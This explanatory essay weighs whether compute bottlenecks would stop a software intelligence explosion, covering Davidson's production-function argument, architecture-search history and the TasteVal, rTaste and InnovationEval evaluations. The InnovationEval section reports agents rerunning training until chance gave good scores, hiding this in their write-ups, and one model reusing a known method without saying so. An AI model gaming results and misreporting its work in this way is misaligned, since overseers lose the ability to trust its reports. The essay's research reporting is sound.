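Tom Davidson sets out the sceptics' case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), before arguing against it. In the plain version, a lab with unlimited researchers eventually makes the best possible use of its compute. After that it slows down, because the remaining ideas are harder to find and each takes more experiments. The precise version borrows a formula that economists use for output from labour and capital:

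Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research. The weight α is 0.5 in Davidson's examples, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace cannot exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's. The table gives the pace relative to today's for several values of ρ.

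| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no limit |

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used a value of about −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson reports that estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, and thinks the value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as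 its best one instead of its median one.

Davidson also argues that labs need experiments, and that the number they can run on the same processors is not fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Researchers with more time to think could also design more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop them sooner. In the extreme case, an unlimited number of AI systems could work through a neural network's arithmetic by reasoning alone, without running the experiment. Davidson claims only that thinking can replace compute in principle, not that anyone could do this in practice.

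The effect of better experiment choices depends on where they enter the formula. If they count as better labour, they are part of L and the ceiling applies. If they work like additional compute, which is the assumption behind the compute multiplier, a researcher with a multiplier of m turns K into mK, and the ceiling rises to m × 2^(1/|ρ|). With ρ at −0.4, a multiplier of 2 would raise it from 5.7 to 11.3. But a one-time rise in m gives only a single speed-up, so for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware, something like m has to keep rising.

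Forecasters who expect rapid acceleration count on such a rise. They call the skill research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The best-known of these forecasts, the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes that very strong coding agents will mature into research agents with a better understanding of experiments, according to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring taste, describes it as a multiplier on compute efficiency, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from less compute. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that taste has a lot of room to improve step by step, and that the gains would add to those from faster thinking and more copies.

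### What automated search might imply

Neural architecture search could support at least three conclusions about this dispute. A pessimist could point out that searches that used thousands of GPU-days barely beat random choice, and infer that choosing experiments better would help little. An optimist could point out that the compute needed for a search fell by a factor of more than ten thousand between 2016 and 2018, and infer that research can become enormously more efficient on the same hardware. Someone else could consider the whole history irrelevant, because the old programs knew nothing about machine learning and could choose only from options that people had listed. Karpathy has argued something close to this last view. Nobody prominent in the dispute seems to have drawn the other two conclusions from the published results.

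### Searches that barely beat chance

There is good evidence for pessimism about how efficiently machines choose experiments. In 2016, random search with twice the budget outperformed the standard Bayesian methods. In Google's 2018 comparison, evolution and reinforcement learning finished only half a percentage point ahead of random search.

However, the compute bottleneck concerns how many experiments it takes to reach a given result, and methods that end with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many they need. The winner of the 2020 tuning contest needed less than a hundredth as many configurations as random search. The pessimist's inference is sound for narrow search spaces and unreliable scores, but it does not establish a general limit on how many experiments better selection can save.

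Such savings still fall well short of what an intelligence explosion requires. Selection methods improved over the decade, but people designed the better ones. No program in the contest used its results to improve how it searched, so the gains did not feed back into the next round of research.

### A ten-thousandfold fall in compute

The figure optimists cite is also accurate. Zoph and Le's search took 22,400 GPU-days and ENAS took about half a GPU-day, a nearly 45,000-fold reduction before adjusting for faster chips. This supports Davidson's claim that a lab's hardware does not fix the number of experiments it can run.

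Part of the fall reflects how wasteful the first search was. By 2018, a random search of 24 cells could probably match it with a tiny fraction of the compute. That search needed only a smaller search space and a small sample, not shared weights or a clever strategy. When Li and Talwalkar later gave two kinds of random search nearly equal compute, the one with shared weights did only slightly better than the one with early stopping.

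More efficient search also saves less once final training takes up most of the compute. Training the final DARTS network took 1.5 GPU-days, so cutting the search from 0.4 GPU-days to 0.1 reduces the total by only about a sixth. Language-model developers are further from that point, because final training runs use less than half of their research compute. They could save a lot on the rest, but only until final runs make up most of the total.

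The main problem for optimism about automating AI research is that people, not search programs, thought of weight sharing and the other ways to reduce the compute that searches need. AI systems would have to produce such ideas themselves to keep research accelerating.

### Agents that know something

Fortune (2026), in its account of Karpathy's experiment, notes that an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses, while AutoML programs tend to rely on random variation or evolution. This is a fair description, and it means that results from NAS can't simply be extrapolated to modern agents. But it doesn't show that the agents choose experiments well. When Ferreira and colleagues ran both kinds of system on Karpathy's task, an agent free to rewrite the code only matched TPE.

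Two evaluations from October 2026 tested newer agents on harder research problems, and they point in different directions.

### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal from eight new research tasks, which they keep secret so that models cannot train on them. In a similar task that they designed but did not use, a model must choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages.

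The contestant, a person or a model, only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, so programming skill gives little advantage. Each run may use up to 40 hours of processor time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, and at least two of them attempted each task under the same limits. Each model attempted each task six times.

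The table shows some of the results. The final result is measured on a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best expert's.

| Contestant | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result | Experiments per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 49 |
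| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 refused one task. Leaving that task out for everyone, including the experts, gives it a multiplier of 2.25.

The two measures of quality have grown at very different rates since December 2025. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until then and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The final result has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear change of pace. This is probably because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better model can pass the expert's final score many hours sooner and still end only a little above it. Random search slowed down in the same way in the 2020 tuning contest.

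The compute multiplier is the more relevant of the two to the bottleneck dispute, and doubling every three months is the sort of growth an intelligence explosion would need. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into Kokotajlo and colleagues' 2025 forecasting model, the chance that improvements in taste alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, the same trend makes progress self-sustaining over most of the range they consider plausible, but only if AI systems direct all of a lab's research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining in only the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

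Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations. The calculations assume that a trend observed for ten months on single processors will continue in labs that run experiments on thousands, and that the parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out improve just as fast.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

TasteVal directly tests Davidson's claim that careful thought can substitute for compute, because the time a model spends thinking does not count towards its 40 hours of processor time. An older model, Claude Opus 5, had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, so it got more than twice as much from the same processor time at maximum effort as at low.

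Jaffe and Sherburn then kept the model from sitting idle during an experiment by requiring it to write at least 200,000 tokens unless the experiment finished first. The model began to predict results and to list the conditions under which it would abandon a run. On six tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as before and cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the additional thinking may have made no difference.

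A researcher who could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this ability by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs, given each run's earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the score will stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap in about 2030. Prediction can therefore replace some experiments, but models still have to run most of the important ones.

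### What TasteVal leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but they measure only the last two, which *TastyBench* calls tactical taste. Their tasks come with a problem already chosen and a quick, accurate way to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts Opus 5 was compared with had seen their scores. Still, the drop suggests that part of the models' efficiency depends on a clear target, which frontier research often lacks.

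An AI system with web access sorted 540 of the models' official submissions by how far they departed from published work, and found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent any either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. The lack of inventions is therefore weak evidence about how models compare with people. Competitors could do well on these tasks without inventing anything, so TasteVal doesn't test whether a model could have come up with something like weight sharing.

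*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave models more freedom by letting them choose the question. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper, and ranked the five before anyone ran them. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of copies. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three language models judged the results.

The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models were better at proposing such experiments than at identifying them in advance. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment that the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the model had written down first did about as well. The measured advantage of choosing was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Even perfect choice would have gained little, with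 a multiplier of at most 3, because trying five experiments in random order takes three attempts on average to reach the best one.

Kanke had no human baseline. The rankings also did not decide what ran, so the models may not have put much effort into them. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark does use human judgement. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, labelled according to experienced researchers' preferences. Other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Kanke says automated judges do little better than chance at reproducing those preferences. However, agreement with experts is an imperfect test of taste, because nobody runs the proposed experiments to find out who was right.

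### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of a harder test, in which researchers at Epoch AI had an agent carry out a whole research project. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. The researchers compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

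Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing baseline, but it made training much slower. When the evaluators compared scores after similar amounts of time, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both agents reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Architecture-search papers that reported the best of several random seeds had inflated their results in a similar way. An agent can do this far more often than a person, and Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check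 all of its work.

Newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper during training did better but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match those results when the evaluators gave it the paper's text. A lack of taste therefore cannot explain all the failures, since models fell short even when they had the right idea.

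### Why the two results differ

Some of the difference comes from the choice of models. Opus 5.5, which beat the experts on TasteVal, was not tested on InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both and was well behind the experts on TasteVal, with a compute multiplier of 0.59.

Sol's final results show that this cannot be the whole explanation. It achieved 92% of the best expert's improvement on TasteVal, but only 15% of SDPO's improvement on InnovationEval, where it had 75 times as much processor time. One reason is that TasteVal measures improvement from a deliberately weak solution, so sensible tuning and known techniques account for most of the gain. InnovationEval measures improvement over a strong baseline that already includes many known techniques.

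The human standard was also different. An expert on TasteVal had 40 hours of processor time on an assigned problem. SDPO is the published result of a research project, and Epoch AI chose it knowing that it had worked. Most research projects don't produce anything comparable, so a typical human team given the same assignment might also have fallen well short. Owen and Bye had only one such task, and another invention might have given a different result.

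The agents on InnovationEval also had to write and debug their own code. This may have mattered for Fable 5.1, which knew of SDPO but could not make it work. But on TasteVal, letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs made no measurable difference to its multiplier, which was 0.80 compared with 0.84. Those tasks were small and gave quick feedback, so coding mistakes may have been easier to find.

Other studies show the same split between clear, short tasks and long, open ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. The methods were scored on public benchmarks, and a training run took about 30 minutes. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had at most eight hours each, and starting the agents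 on human ideas did not help. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, let agents spend more than $10,000 trying to improve the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It estimated an "expenditure horizon" of $0 to $3,000, which is roughly the budget above which people achieve more than agents for the same money. Those runs were preliminary and date from July 2026, before the models that do best on TasteVal were released.

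This evidence half confirms Karpathy's view. Modern agents are so much more capable than the old search programs that the small gains of 2018 are a poor guide to what they can do, and on well-defined problems the best can now make better use of a processor than an expert can. But they do so by tuning and recombining what people have already invented, as automated search did. The ideas that let search run on thousands of times less computation were of a different kind, and neither evaluation found an agent producing one.

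### From small experiments to large models

All of these tests used small experiments, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on improving the largest models. The earlier evidence on whether results carry over to larger scales is mixed. The NASNet cells worked on larger images and Primer's compute savings held in larger models, but newer changes to the Transformer ranked differently at two model sizes.

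A newsletter post from Epoch AI suggests that the most valuable inventions depend on scale. It discusses an experiment that compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the Transformer at 10^15 operations of training compute, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 10^23 operations, the trend implies a gain of more than 20,000 times, with most of the estimated gain coming from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and those with LSTMs stopped below 10^17.

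Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, distinguishes more sharply between advances that help at any scale and advances that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several advances on a model with 165 million weights. Three that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The team estimates that the Transformer reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models, and attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to advances of this second type. They trained only small models themselves, so their figures for large models are based on other people's work.

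If valuable ideas look worthless in small experiments, even good judgment cannot identify them without large ones. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory that a Transformer needs, which hardly mattered for the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. A search that scored small models on accuracy would have rejected it. The Transformer itself is a less convincing example, because a sixfold saving at 10^15 operations is easy to see. A small experiment would have badly underestimated its advantage but still ranked it first. (The comparison used a modern Transformer, and the original might have done less well.) A search only needs small experiments to rank the candidates correctly, and a gain can grow with scale without changing the ranking.

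Davidson also replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute and researchers can now run fewer experiments close to that size. Josephson answers that what counts as a small experiment has grown. One at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal advances that depend on scale. TasteVal, which uses a single processor, is tiny by that standard, and its multiplier has not yet been tested at the size where Josephson expects the most important discoveries.

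Epoch AI's post raises a second problem, which is that an invention may need larger training runs to pay off even after someone has found it. If much of the measured progress in algorithms came from training larger models with a few inventions that work better at scale, holding training compute fixed would remove that source of progress, however well AI systems chose their experiments. Existing models of an intelligence explosion leave this out and may count gains from scaling as gains from research effort. The post also gives reasons to doubt that the limit is strict. Better training data may explain much of the progress, and improving data may not require larger runs. AI researchers might also find inventions that pay off at the scale labs have already reached.

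After weighing this evidence, the post's author considers an explosion less likely and gives about a 15% chance that software improves by a factor of 100,000 within a year. Davidson, who set out to answer the compute objection, puts the chance of an equally large gain without new hardware at 10% to 40%.
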